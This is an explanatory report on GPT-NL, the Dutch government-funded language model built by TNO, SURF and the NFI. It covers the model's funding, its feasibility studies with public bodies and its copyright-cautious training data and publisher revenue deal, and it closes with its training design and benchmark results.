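# GPT-NL: the Dutch publicly funded language model

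## What is GPT-NL, who pays for it and how far has it got?

GPT-NL is a large language model for Dutch and English, a program that writes text in reply to text, like the models behind ChatGPT. The research organisation TNO, the IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), all Dutch non-profits, built it with €13.5 million from the Dutch government. They announced the project in November 2023 and finished the main training in December 2025. A small group of organisations has been trying out a test version since February 2026. The partners trained GPT-NL from scratch instead of adapting someone else's model, and they used only text they considered lawful to use, including newspaper archives under an agreement with the Dutch news publishers.

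Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure training text in the same unit. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers used together to predict the next token from the text so far. GPT-NL has 26 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines.

In pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but does not follow instructions. TNO's *GPT-NL* (2026), a set of project slides from March of that year, gives the example of asking what year *The Godfather* first came out. The base model correctly begins with 1972 but then continues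 with 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on, because a list of years is also a plausible continuation. Instruction tuning, the shorter second stage, trains the base model on example requests with suitable responses, so that it learns to answer the question and stop. Developers now often add further rounds, one to bring the model's tone and caution closer to what people prefer and one to raise its scores on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In 2025 the GPT-NL team concentrated on instruction tuning.

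### The partners and their reasons

TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, leads the work and employs GPT-NL's product manager, Saskia Lensink. SURF serves Dutch universities and research institutes and runs Snellius, the national supercomputer on which the partners trained the model, according to HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026). The NFI, the state's forensic laboratory, contributes its experience as a heavy user. According to the project's February progress report, TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), investigators have needed language models for years because no human expert can read terabytes of evidence quickly.

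TNO's announcement of 2 November 2023, *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), put digital sovereignty first, meaning a country's ability to run and control key digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. It also promised more public expertise in generative AI and respect for data ownership. At a symposium a year later, Lensink (2024) argued in more detail that many existing models had been trained on data with little or no Dutch, that they offered too little assurance on bias, inclusivity and explainability by European standards, and that using them meant relying on foreign multinationals. She also raised privacy and intellectual property.

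Some of these reasons could hold even if others fail. How well a model handles Dutch can be measured, and a foreign model with only a small share of Dutch in its data may still handle it well. TNO's *GPT-NL*, a page of the organisation's venture arm, describes conversation with such models in Dutch as little more than a translation of English data, but offers no measurement in support. The arguments from privacy, copyright and dependence would still apply, up to a point, if American models turned out to write better Dutch, but a sovereign model that nobody uses would not reduce dependence. Lokke Moerel, a professor of law at Tilburg University who advised the project, also argues in the progress report that Europe has no bargaining power if it only writes rules for technology that others build.

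### What the model is for

TNO's slides list three core tasks for GPT-NL: summarising text, simplifying it (for instance, turning an official letter into plain language), and answering questions from supplied documents. The third uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. In all three tasks the model works from text it is given, so performance depends more on command of language than on recalling many facts. This suits a developer with a limited budget and limited training text.

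GPT-NL's team members told Privacy First, the campaign group behind the Dutch Privacy Awards, that they do not mean to compete with the largest international models (*GPT-NL*, 2026). They see the model's strength in specialised applications, for organisations that want to keep control of their data and infrastructure. "We are not building a Ferrari," Lensink says in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026). She compares GPT-NL to a Fiat for some purposes and perhaps a bicycle for others, and says that both are everywhere and useful every day.

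Descriptions of the intended users have varied more. In 2023 TNO said that universities, researchers and governments would use GPT-NL to explore what language models can do. Its venture arm now presents GPT-NL as a product for professional and enterprise use. In Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), the government's news service expects public services to use the model first and commercial users to follow.

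### The money

The €13.5 million comes from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, under a scheme for applied-research facilities. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency provides it on the ministry's behalf, according to TNO's project page, *GPT‑NL*. The team has about 25 people from several organisations, and Lensink calls the budget "relatively modest" for a model built from scratch.

Public money paid for building GPT-NL, but a condition of the subsidy is that users pay to keep it running. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) explains that the partners supply the weights on request and must set their charges to recover the continuing costs of operation.

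Some organisations already pay for or host an early feasibility study with the test version. TNO calls them launching customers, and according to Computer Weekly they pay for staff hours, a licence and an optional community fee. The biggest is another ministry, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, which is responsible for digital government. It finances three of the first five studies, though the progress report does not include the amount. The national digitalisation strategy names GPT-NL under its AI priority. Marco de Bruijn, an AI policy officer at the ministry, told Digital Government that supporting GPT-NL "and other trustworthy European language models" was the ministry's responsibility. In September 2026 Digital Government reported that TNO had surveyed open and European language models for the ministry, which suggests that the ministry is also considering alternatives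 to GPT-NL.

Some members of parliament wanted a firmer commitment. On 17 June, *Motie van de leden El Boujdaini en Kathmann* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026) proposed that the House ask the government to act as launching customer for GPT-NL. They cited the state's importance as a buyer of IT and the coalition agreement, under which the state should more often be the first customer for innovative technology. Since the Interior Ministry was already financing three studies by then, the motion makes most sense as a call for the government as a whole to buy GPT-NL.

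TNO's venture arm lists GPT-NL in its portfolio and invites organisations to sign up, but it doesn't name a separate company for the model. In the progress report, Lensink says people ask her whether GPT-NL will one day end up in American hands. She answers that public organisations hold it and that TNO will never become American.

### From announcement to test version

The 2023 announcement planned a year for developing the model, followed by an exploitation phase, but pre-training did not begin until 16 June 2025, more than nineteen months after the announcement. It ended on 15 December. The team first had to find lawful text, and according to the progress report, the partners had no blueprint for this and worked out the method as they went along. Staff took turns monitoring the training throughout the summer.

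A month into the run, TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced the publishers' agreement and said that the last quarter of the year would be spent improving the model and preparing it for first use. The test version reached its first users in February 2026. Press coverage overstated this release. CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026), summarising a report by the technology site Tweakers, called the model a sovereign alternative for universities, researchers and public authorities, but the progress report of the same day told researchers that they would have to wait for the wider release in the second half of the year.

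The expected date of that release has since moved towards the end of its window. In February Frank Brinkkemper, the project's R&D manager, spoke of an autumn release, possibly through hosting companies. Organisations would take out a professional licence, and a hosted version would follow so that they wouldn't have to run the model themselves. In June the national library, the KB, wrote that the public version was due at the end of the year. On 25 November 2026, TNO's project page showed neither a release nor a price, and it still referred readers to the February report for the state of the project. Computer Weekly had reported in the spring that the partners had not yet set a price for the wider market.

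### The feasibility studies

In each study, a TNO team installs GPT-NL on the customer's own servers, runs tests over three to six months and then adapts the model to particular uses. The studies test whether the model runs on the customer's hardware and does the customer's work well enough.

The Interior Ministry's three studies all concern how government communicates with citizens. The first involves Gem, a chatbot about six years old that nearly thirty municipalities use every day and that handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. GPT-NL answers residents' questions, and the researchers judge the quality of the answers on matters that municipalities care about. The second involves HIP, named after the Dutch words for clear, intelligent and productive, which helps civil servants draft letters and check that they are understandable. This is important when a letter is about debts or benefits.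 The study compares GPT-NL with the best-performing model that HIP uses now. The third involves a digital assistant that the ministry is building to answer questions using information from Overheid.nl, the government's central website, and later from other official sources. The researchers compare GPT-NL's answers with those of the commercial model that the assistant now uses.

The NFI trains GPT-NL further on forensic data and then tests whether it sorts evidence into categories better than the models its investigators already have. This is perhaps the most demanding of the five tests, because GPT-NL is compared with tools that specialists chose for exactly this task.

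TNO's own study is the least defined, because TNO had not yet chosen a task for the model when the study began. It looks at running GPT-NL on TNO's own servers. Many TNO projects involve confidential government documents or sensitive personal data. TNO's internal rule for generative AI is "Copilot, unless", meaning that staff use Microsoft's assistant by default, and GPT-NL is a candidate for the cases where they cannot. The organisation leading a sovereign Dutch model therefore keeps an American product as its everyday tool, although the rule also defines fairly precisely the niche that GPT-NL could fill.

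In February, Brinkkemper mentioned customers from ministries, the security field, large financial institutions and companies, and said the project was working towards ten. The first five studies came from three organisations, two of which had built the model. Computer Weekly called this a pragmatic choice and pointed out that the model's claimed relevance across many sectors had not yet been properly tested.

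The KB broadened the group a little in June 2026. It had been a member of the Content Board, through which GPT-NL's data suppliers can take part in the project, since 2024, and had contributed out-of-copyright Dutch texts from its collections. Its study, planned to run on Snellius until mid-November, examines whether a RAG assistant can help people search part of Delpher, the library's online archive of newspapers, books and magazines. The researchers use only material more than 140 years old to avoid copyright problems. This makes the test unusual, because nineteenth-century Dutch differs in spelling and vocabulary from what a ministry writes today, and the model may already have been trained on some of the test material, since the library also supplied old texts for training.

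On 10 November, TNO's site reported on a trial at the newspaper publisher DPG Media. Its newsrooms want to know whether they can use a Dutch model to support journalists without losing their own tone, standards and editorial autonomy.

On the schedule Computer Weekly describes, the studies that began in February should have finished testing by about the end of August, but TNO's project page reported no results from any of them in late November. TNO has released benchmark scores from its own testing, but they do not show whether GPT-NL writes a better letter about benefits than the model HIP already has. For that comparison and the other four, only descriptions of the set-up are public, with no figures.

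### Plans for a successor

Lensink says in the progress report that the team is exploring a more powerful successor with several languages and more functions, and that better RAG and support for speech will come sooner. The March slides label the next step "GPT-EU 2+", which suggests a European project more than a Dutch one. Jesse van Oort, who led the collection of the training data, says in TNO's *Time setter story* about him (2026) that he hopes GPT-NL will be the obvious choice within two years for organisations that highly value transparency and trustworthiness.

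Money is the obstacle. Computer Weekly judges that €13.5 million is not enough to complement or compete with the leading models, and Lensink says many people realised only late that the work does not end with a first version. Moerel sees this as a common problem in the Netherlands, which often finds starting capital for an experiment but much less often the money for the next step. The progress report gives no budget for a successor, and the team has put off actively gathering text for version 2.0 while it works on the feasibility studies and the wider release of version 1.0.

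## Where does the training text come from, and what do its suppliers get?

GPT-NL's developers use a text only if its copyright has expired, its maker has released it under a generous open licence, a public body has published it, or the rightholder has signed an agreement with the project. The last of these is opt-in licensing, under which a protected work is excluded until its owner agrees. UKB (2025), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, reports that, according to the project's website, suppliers must own the rights in their data or hold a valid licence from the owner.

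### How the rule compares with the law

European law requires less. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the text and data mining exception, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightholder has opted out. Article 3 gives scientific research a broader exception, with no opt-out, but UKB's copyright working group concluded that GPT-NL cannot rely on it because TNO will also offer the model to companies. If training a language model counts as text and data mining, which is the prevailing view, TNO could have collected much of the open web and left out whatever carried an opt-out.

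Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* why the team didn't start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as many developers do. Common Crawl's makers respect only opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file that site owners use to keep crawlers away. Rightholders may also opt out in other machine-readable ways, and the team knew of no crawler that recognises them all with an acceptable error rate. Where the law was unclear, the team chose the more cautious interpretation.

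Paul Keller argues in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) that this goes well beyond respecting copyright law and comes closer to what many rightholders would like the law to be. He blames the rule for much of the model's weakness on benchmarks. The rule reduced the amount of text available for training. HPLT, an EU-funded collection of web text, has more than 150 billion Dutch tokens, while GPT-NL's public and licensed sources together come to about 61 billion. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, puts the figure below 55 billion. Lensink's 2024 slides gave a target of at least 500 billion.

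The law may move towards the project's position. In a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, a Munich court ruled in 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, and that the mining exception did not cover this. The ruling was still open to appeal when UKB's working group discussed it that December, and it concerned memorised lyrics, a narrower matter than training in general. The Spanish and Portuguese governments go further and hold that Article 4 does not apply to AI training at all. If the courts agree, developers will need permission in advance, and rightholders could ask a judge to take a model trained without it off the market. GPT-NL's rule would help protect it from that risk.

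Student theses show how much the two standards differ. SURF asked the university libraries for openly licensed documents from their online repositories, and the libraries' directors then asked the working group about theses, dissertations and other articles. The group found that no university had told its students that they could opt out of commercial text mining, and it knew of no student who had done so. On a plain reading of Article 4, a developer could therefore use any thesis that was freely available online. The working group still ruled out retroactive permission, on ethical grounds and because universities owe their students a duty of care.

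Its conditions are demanding:

- For existing theses, someone must get permission from each former student.
- For existing dissertations, the author must agree, or the publisher if the author has transferred the rights.
- For future theses and dissertations, universities must first rewrite the licence that authors sign and set up a way to process refusals. Dissertations also require a change to the doctoral regulations.
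- Paywalled articles that universities may show in their repositories six months after publication stay out, because the publishers hold the rights.

The group discussed whether GPT-NL's developers should drop their principle and scrape the repositories as other companies do, and called that idea unethical and downright hypocritical. The advice is dated 16 December 2025, the day after pre-training ended, so it could only affect later versions.

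### Why Wikipedia is missing

The project accepts only two Creative Commons licences: CC-0, under which makers waive their rights, and CC-BY, under which anyone may reuse a work if they credit its maker. It rejects licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. It also rejects ShareAlike licences, such as Wikipedia's, which require people who adapt a work to release the result on the same terms. Van Oort and colleagues reason that models can memorise parts of their training text, so a court might treat a model as an adaptation of it. The partners might then have to release GPT-NL under a ShareAlike licence, which would make it harder to sell the model on their own terms.

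Keller finds the exclusion of Dutch Wikipedia hard to understand. He calls the site easily the most comprehensive body of high-quality Dutch text available without an opt-out, and its licence expressly allows reuse. He writes in Open Future's analysis, citing the legal scholars Senftleben and Szkalej, that the licence's ShareAlike condition almost certainly does not apply to model weights.

The project's cautious assumption also causes problems for text that it does accept. If a model is an adaptation of its training text, the conditions of CC-BY ought to apply too, and reusers would have to credit each maker and indicate what they changed. UKB's working group raised this problem. A language model's answer usually draws on many texts at once, and nobody can say which, so the group urged the library directors to withdraw their earlier statement that they had no objection to the use of CC-BY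 articles. The objection is a good one, although a withdrawal would have made little difference to GPT-NL, which already had 48 billion tokens of English academic papers from another collection. The project gives some credit by naming its source collections, but it is uncertain whether that satisfies the licence. Keller's reading of the law would remove the problem, while the project's own reading, if applied consistently, might shrink the collection further.

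The team used Wikidata as a substitute for Wikipedia. Wikidata is a CC-0 database that stores facts as triples, such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". A script turned each triple into a Dutch sentence, and Microsoft's language model Phi-4 rephrased the results to make them less repetitive. The team then removed trivial facts and people without a Wikipedia page. Van Oort and colleagues concede that the prose is still not as good as human writing.

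### What is in the public part

The GPT-NL Public Corpus contains all the openly available text used in the first version of the model. The team has published it under a CC-BY licence on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The corpus has 21 Dutch-only collections at its core and contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code, and 48 billion of German and Danish. The licensed text, about 25 billion more Dutch tokens, remains private, and the project releases only a description of it.

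The Dutch part breaks down as follows, with the paper's individual collections grouped by kind.

| Source of the Dutch text | Billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Council documents, mainly municipal | 14.1 |
| Other Dutch government and parliamentary documents | 6.8 |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 |
| Out-of-copyright texts from the national library and archives | 4.1 |
| Court rulings | 2.3 |
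| Belgian company bylaws and EU documents | 1.4 |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 |
| Teaching materials and research | 0.15 |
| Web pages | 0.04 |

Nearly two-thirds of this was written by Dutch public bodies. Their writing suits a model meant for official letters but includes little everyday prose. About three-quarters of the English comes from public-domain books and newspapers. According to the paper, the corpus has little recent information about the world, and the team relied on licensed text, especially news, to fill that gap.

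### How much permission is there?

TNO and its partners often describe the data in terms of permission and agreement, which is accurate for the newspapers and other contracted suppliers. But about nine-tenths of the public corpus, by token count, comes from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text assembled by the organisation PleIAs. The GPT-NL team selected suitable parts and cleaned them again. Books whose copyright has expired need no permission, and nobody can give it. Programmers and YouTube creators who chose an open licence gave permission to everyone, often before they could have had a model like GPT-NL in mind. "Lawfully obtained" is a fair description of all this data, but "used with explicit permission" is true only if an open licence counts as explicit permission and public-domain text is left aside.

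The team took more care with web pages than with any other source. With the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven, it built C5, a tool and dataset that finds Creative Commons licences in Common Crawl. Simpler tools search for a licence link anywhere on the page, so they may mistake a notice about a website's icons for a licence to its text. C5 also records where the licence appears on the page and whether it conflicts with another. For GPT-NL, the team kept only sites with suitable licences in the header or footer, then manually checked each site with more than 250,000 words. C5 has 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from seven crawls, but only 37 million words survived this filter. Some text was removed because its licence was unsuitable, but the result still shows how little Dutch web text a developer can use with near certainty about its licence.

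The machine-made text fits the project's principles less well. TNO's project page says that building from scratch keeps GPT-NL from inheriting unclear data, copyright risks or personal data from existing models. Yet such models produced about a fifth of the public Dutch text. Phi-4 wrote the Wikidata sentences, and Google's MADLAD-400 translated the English and Spanish YouTube transcripts. Neither model was trained under GPT-NL's sourcing rule. Van Oort and colleagues answer that the knowledge came from a lawful source and that the models only reworded or translated it, which reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't remove it.

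### Cleaning and personal data

Before accepting a collection, the team ran a sample through software that standardises the text, detects its language and applies eleven quality measures, such as the number of repeated lines. Staff then read borderline examples and adjusted the thresholds for each collection, because a language filter set for standard Dutch might throw out dialect. Once they had filtered the full collection, they removed personal data, harmful language and duplicates. They looked for duplicates only within each collection, so a council document may appear several times across the training text.

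In the final step, a risk analysis, the team could reject a collection or limit how often its text was repeated during training (upsampling). The team had already left out forums such as Reddit to reduce offensive and discriminatory content. It accepted historical archives with a lot of harmful content because they also hold much of Dutch cultural history. Van Oort and colleagues warn other developers to inspect these archives before using them, and note that any large corpus under-represents many groups.

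Lensink's 2024 slides set out a plan for handling personal data. Software would first pick out documents that might contain such data. Pattern matching would remove phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers, and a name-recognition program would find people's names. The team would then replace the names of people who are not public figures. The slides exempt Wikipedia from this process, so the team may still have expected to use it.

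To check the result, the team read 100 documents. The software had sometimes replaced harmless text, but the team found no personal data that it had missed. Even if the 100 documents were a random sample, this result is consistent with the software missing personal data in up to about 3% of all documents, and there are more than 750,000 court rulings alone. The published check also covers only the public corpus, not the newspapers, which contain many names.

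The case that GPT-NL complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, therefore rests mainly on the project's own work. The law firm Morrison Foerster, where Moerel is a partner, and a TNO colleague gave legal guidance on the corpus. Privacy First's September 2026 article presents GPT-NL as an entrant in the Dutch Privacy Awards and describes its aims, but it is not an audit. UKB's working group expressly left privacy out of its advice.

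### The agreement with the news publishers

The largest licensed collection comes from members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers, and from the news agency ANP. In July 2025 TNO announced that these suppliers would provide more than 20 billion tokens, including articles from over 30 national and regional titles. TNO expected this to double the high-quality Dutch text available for training. The publishers include DPG Media, Mediahuis and De Groene Amsterdammer, and the agreement also covers the news site NU.nl and the broadcasters RTL Nieuws and BNR.

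The publishers had reason to hesitate, because AI companies had already scraped their articles without payment and readers can now get news summaries from chatbots almost for free. According to TNO's progress report, the publishers worried about what would happen to their text inside a model, and the project added measures to stop anyone from extracting articles by technical means. TNO's announcement doesn't explain how these measures work. The measures matter more for GPT-NL than for a chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers, because customers will have the weights and can query the model as often as they like.

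The publishers received no money up front. According to the project's September 2025 slides, licensing the data in advance would have cost millions of euros, which the team could not afford. Instead, half the revenue from commercial licences goes to the owners of the data and half to continuing GPT-NL. Suppliers can take their share in money or use it towards access to the model. Open Future reports that, under the published rules, contributors receive half of the *net* licence revenue, which is pooled and divided using a formula based on usage.

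Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-NL earned €2 million in net licence revenue in a year. Contributors would share €1 million, and the project would keep €1 million for further work. If, for simplicity, the contributors' share were divided in proportion to the licensed Dutch text each party supplied, the news organisations, with about 20 of the 25 billion tokens, would receive around €800,000. Divided equally among 30 titles, that is less than €27,000 each, which is not enough to employ one full-time journalist.

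Publishers could get even less if "net" means after deducting the running costs that users must cover, because a price that only just covers those costs would leave almost nothing to share. TNO also made the publishers' payment depend on the model's release, which is still pending.

### A say in the project, and a way out

Suppliers can also get a say in the project by joining its Content Board. According to Computable, a Dutch IT news site, a supplier first discusses the terms and signs a "content contributor agreement", then sends its data through a secure link. The developers remove personal data, and in a final conversation the supplier can choose to join the board. TNO set up the board because it wanted suppliers to share an interest in the model's success instead of selling their data once and leaving. The KB got its say through the board. An open-source programmer whose code came through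 Common Corpus has no contributor agreement and cannot join the board by this route.

The team originally planned to let suppliers join and withdraw at any time. But the developers cannot retrain the model for every withdrawal, and they would also have to make sure that every customer switched to the new version. A supplier who leaves now has two options. The project can take measures to keep the supplier's content from reappearing in the model's output, or the supplier can keep receiving payment until a new version comes out. TNO says it wants to avoid a "Hotel California" feeling, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. Under either option, though, what the current model has learned from the text stays in its weights, so a supplier cannot withdraw completely until a new version replaces it.

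### Will the suppliers be paid?

Keller doubts that the publishers will earn much. In Open Future's analysis, he writes that half the revenue of a model that cannot compete is half of "next to nothing". He proposes a levy set by law, which all companies would pay on the revenue from commercial AI models trained on publicly available information. Article 4's opt-out would disappear, so rightholders could no longer refuse to let their work be used for training. In return, they would gain a right to payment that they could not sign away. The money could also support libraries, archives and open projects such as Wikipedia, which seldom have the exclusive rights or bargaining power to negotiate a licence. Keller points out that GPT-NL already has the common fund and the formula for dividing it that a levy would need, but lacks the revenue of the large AI companies.

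His point about revenue is hard to dispute unless GPT-NL finds far more paying customers than it has now. The levy is a less direct criticism of the project, since it would need new legislation and TNO could not have imposed it. Rightholders have so far opposed such proposals. The publishers may also value the agreement for more than the money. NDP's chair, Rien van Beemen, called it a precedent that strengthens journalism, because it shows that a developer can ask first and pay. Under a levy, publishers would give up that right to be asked. According to the progress report, the project is building an ecosystem and not a "profit machine", and one supplier's data is rarely worth much without the other suppliers' data.

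The Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, says it remains unclear whether and how journalists and other authors will be paid under the NDP agreement. The project states in its slides that journalists and other creators should be paid for their work, but it promises the money to the owners of the data. Publishers usually own newspaper archives, so a journalist's share will depend on what each publisher decides to pass on.

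## How was the model built, and how well does it perform?

Most public knowledge of GPT-NL's training comes from TNO's 109-page *System Architecture Document*, dated 22 December 2025 (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025). The *System Architecture Document* describes the model's design, settings and test results, including many unfavourable ones. However, it is carelessly edited, and several of its figures contradict each other.

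### Design and size

GPT-NL is a transformer with 26,034,640,896 parameters. Nearly all current language models use this design. It turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes these lists through 48 layers. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model gives each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

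The team also trained its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, on 120 gigabytes of sample text. Tokenizers made for many languages often break Dutch words into small pieces, which makes a model slower and more expensive to run. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of pieces but requires more parameters, about 790 million for 128,000 entries at GPT-NL's width. The team considered its tokenizer a good compromise compared with that of Salamandra, a multilingual model with a vocabulary twice as large.

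The choice of 26 billion parameters was also a compromise. The team thought that a model of about 7 billion would not summarise documents or answer questions about them well enough, and that one of 70 billion or more would need more computing power than the team had. Scaling laws, which are formulas for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text, gave a size of about 40 billion. But they cover only the computation used in training, and every customer also has to run the model. A smaller model trained for longer needs less computing power to run and loses little quality.

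### Chips and computation

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues are inconsistent about whose design they followed. In their overview they twice name Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model family, but in the design chapter they name Meta's Llama 3 and give reasons for choosing it. The detailed settings support Llama 3. GPT-NL has the same activation function and the same setting for encoding word positions as Llama 3, and its tokenizer closely follows Llama's. TNO's March slides, *GPT-NL* (2026), also name Llama 3.

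The sources also give three different figures for the number of Snellius nodes (separate computers) used in the training run. Each node had four Nvidia H100 chips. The overview lists 220 nodes in one place and 202 in another, while the settings table and the training launch script both list 22, or 88 chips in total.

The training speed confirms the lower figure of 88 chips. Training computation is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments. The whole run therefore took about 6 × 26 billion × 1.98 trillion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. One pass over 520 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations and, according to the slides, lasted about a month and a half. At that speed, each of 88 chips would have run at about a quarter of its theoretical peak, which is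 believable for a run with interruptions, whereas each of 880 chips would have run at about 2%.

### Three passes and a final phase

The team pre-trained the model in three passes, or epochs, over a prepared mixture of text, followed by a shorter final phase on better text. During the passes, the team kept the size of the training algorithm's adjustments constant so that it could add text between passes or train for longer without planning the whole run in advance. In the final phase, it gradually reduced the size of the adjustments, which usually improves the model further. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues report the following token counts, in billions:

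| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 280 | 269 | 269 | 266 |
| Dutch | 140 | 117 | 117 | 73 |
| Computer code | 84 | 81 | 81 | 32 |
| Other languages | 56 | 54 | 54 | 8 |
| Total | 560 | 520 | 520 | 379 |

These figures include repeats. When training began, the team had only about 21 billion tokens of Dutch. It set aside 2% for testing and repeated the remaining 20.7 billion tokens 6.75 times. This produced 140 billion tokens, making Dutch a quarter of the first pass, as the team intended.

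More Dutch text, including the newspapers, arrived during the first pass and roughly tripled the supply to 61 billion tokens. In each of the next two passes, the older text appeared once and the new text 2.74 times. By the end of the third pass, the model had gone through the older Dutch text nearly nine times and the new text about five and a half times. A model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. Repetition also makes it more likely that the model can reproduce passages word for word, which was one of the publishers' worries.

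For the final phase, the team planned to use only text from sources it had rated as high quality, such as newspapers and council documents, and to raise the Dutch share to 35%. But in the token table, Dutch makes up only 19% of that phase. Another table lists the same mixture for the final phase as for the second and third passes, including low-quality text, probably because of a copying error.

The 19% is probably a mistake too. The table's figures for code and other languages are exactly 20% and 5% of 158.6 billion tokens, the shares the team had planned. Dutch at 35% of that total would be 55.5 billion tokens, which the team could reach by repeating its high-quality Dutch text 1.225 times. Applying the same rate to *all* the Dutch text gives 73.2 billion, the figure in the table. The table's English figure can be reproduced in the same way.

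So the final phase probably did reach 35% Dutch, but with about 159 billion tokens instead of 379 billion. The published number of training steps also fits a phase of well under 200 billion tokens. This would lower the total for the whole run from 1.98 trillion tokens to about 1.76 trillion, and the estimated computation only slightly, to 2.7 × 10²³ operations.

### Longer documents

During pre-training, GPT-NL handled at most 4,096 tokens at a time, perhaps 2,500 to 3,000 Dutch words. This is short for a model meant to summarise reports and answer questions from documents. The team later extended the limit by rescaling how the model encodes word positions, and tested a version from the end of the second pass at up to 16,384 tokens.

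The tests included finding planted sentences in irrelevant text, tracing chains of references and answering questions about long passages. On average, GPT-NL scored 0.80 out of 1 at 4,096 tokens and 0.70 at 16,384, while Llama 3.1 scored 0.95 and 0.92. On one set of questions about supplied passages, GPT-NL's score fell from 0.52 to 0.42 and Llama 3.1's from 0.77 to 0.71. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues call GPT-NL's results far inferior to those of leading models and even of smaller models a couple of years old. They add that GPT-NL also does badly at its original context length. These weaknesses matter more for GPT-NL's core tasks than a low score on general knowledge.

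### The base model's scores

The team tested the base model with EuroEval, a public set of benchmarks for European languages. EuroEval runs each test ten times on resampled data. Its prompts usually include a few worked examples so that even a base model can pick up the pattern.

| Task | Dutch | English | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 90 | 58 | 0 = chance, 100 = perfect |
| Recognising names | 36 | 38 | 0 = none right, 100 = perfect |
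| Grammatical acceptability | 19 | 17 | 0 = chance, 100 = perfect |
| Reading comprehension | 51 | 66 | percentage of exact answers |
| Knowledge | 2 | 10 | 0 = chance, 100 = perfect |
| Common sense | −2 | 3 | 0 = chance, 100 = perfect |
| Summarisation | 61 | 67 | similarity to a reference summary |

Four of these tasks use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a model's answers track the correct ones. Guessing or always picking the same option scores about 0, however many options there are. When a test has two equally common answers, a score of 90 means about 95% of the model's answers are right, and 19 means about 60%. With four options, a score of 2 means about 26 or 27% are right, compared with 25% for guessing. The −2 for common sense is also no better than guessing, and the minus sign is probably noise.

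The score for recognising names combines the share of names in a text that the model finds with the share of names it reports that are correct. The reading comprehension score counts only answers that match the expected wording exactly, so a correct answer in different words doesn't count.

The summarisation scale is the most misleading. Software uses another language model's representation of meaning to compare the words in the model's summary with those in a reference summary. Even a poor summary in ordinary Dutch shares a lot with a good one, so scores cluster well above zero. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues describe a score of 61 as acceptable, but in Open Future's analysis, Keller puts the practical minimum at about 61, the score of a small model that can't summarise Dutch well.

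GPT-NL's strong sentiment score shows that it can understand the general meaning of a Dutch text and classify its sentiment in one word. Its score of 19 for acceptability is more surprising for a model built for Dutch, because the task is only to say whether a sentence is grammatical. A model can write better than it judges grammar, but this result doesn't support the idea that training from scratch has given GPT-NL an unusually good command of Dutch.

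### After instruction tuning

The team tuned the model on up to 409,000 examples of requests and answers. Human annotators wrote 15,000 of them in Dutch for the project, and nearly 18,000 came from Goeievraag, a Dutch question-and-answer forum, under a paid licence. Together these make up only about 8% of the total. Almost half consists of English exercises on scientific papers and mathematical word problems, which are not very similar to tasks such as drafting a municipal letter. The team remained cautious about sources and rejected ShareAlike datasets. It also rejected examples written by other language models, which many developers now use in large numbers.

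The team tried three ways of selecting the best examples, and all of them gave worse results than using all the examples. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues conclude that they had too little data to be selective.

In the internal test, the Chinese language model Qwen 3 graded answers to requests from the same sources as the tuning examples. Tuning improved GPT-NL's results on every kind of task. OLMo 2, an American open model with 32 billion parameters that had processed about six times as much text during training, did only slightly better after the same tuning. But on EuroEval, a benchmark whose questions came from other sources, GPT-NL showed "widespread underperformance across numerous task categories", particularly reasoning and knowledge.

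The EuroEval result is a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar work, because the internal test rewards a model for matching the style of its own tuning data. OLMo 2 with its makers' own tuning data did worse on that test. But all these experiments used a version of GPT-NL from the end of the second pass, not the version that customers received in February. The team also failed to reproduce OLMo 2's known results with its makers' tuning data, and could not rule out that a difference in its own set-up was the cause. It described the work as still in an "exploratory phase".

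### Better than GPT-3?

The project's public statements were more positive. In TNO's *GPT-NL Progress Report #2* (February 2026), Lensink said that GPT-NL summarised better than "ChatGPT-3". Computer Weekly repeated the claim, but attributed it to Brinkkemper and gave the comparison as GPT-3. It matters which model was meant, because GPT-3 came out in 2020, while ChatGPT launched in late 2022 with the better GPT-3.5.

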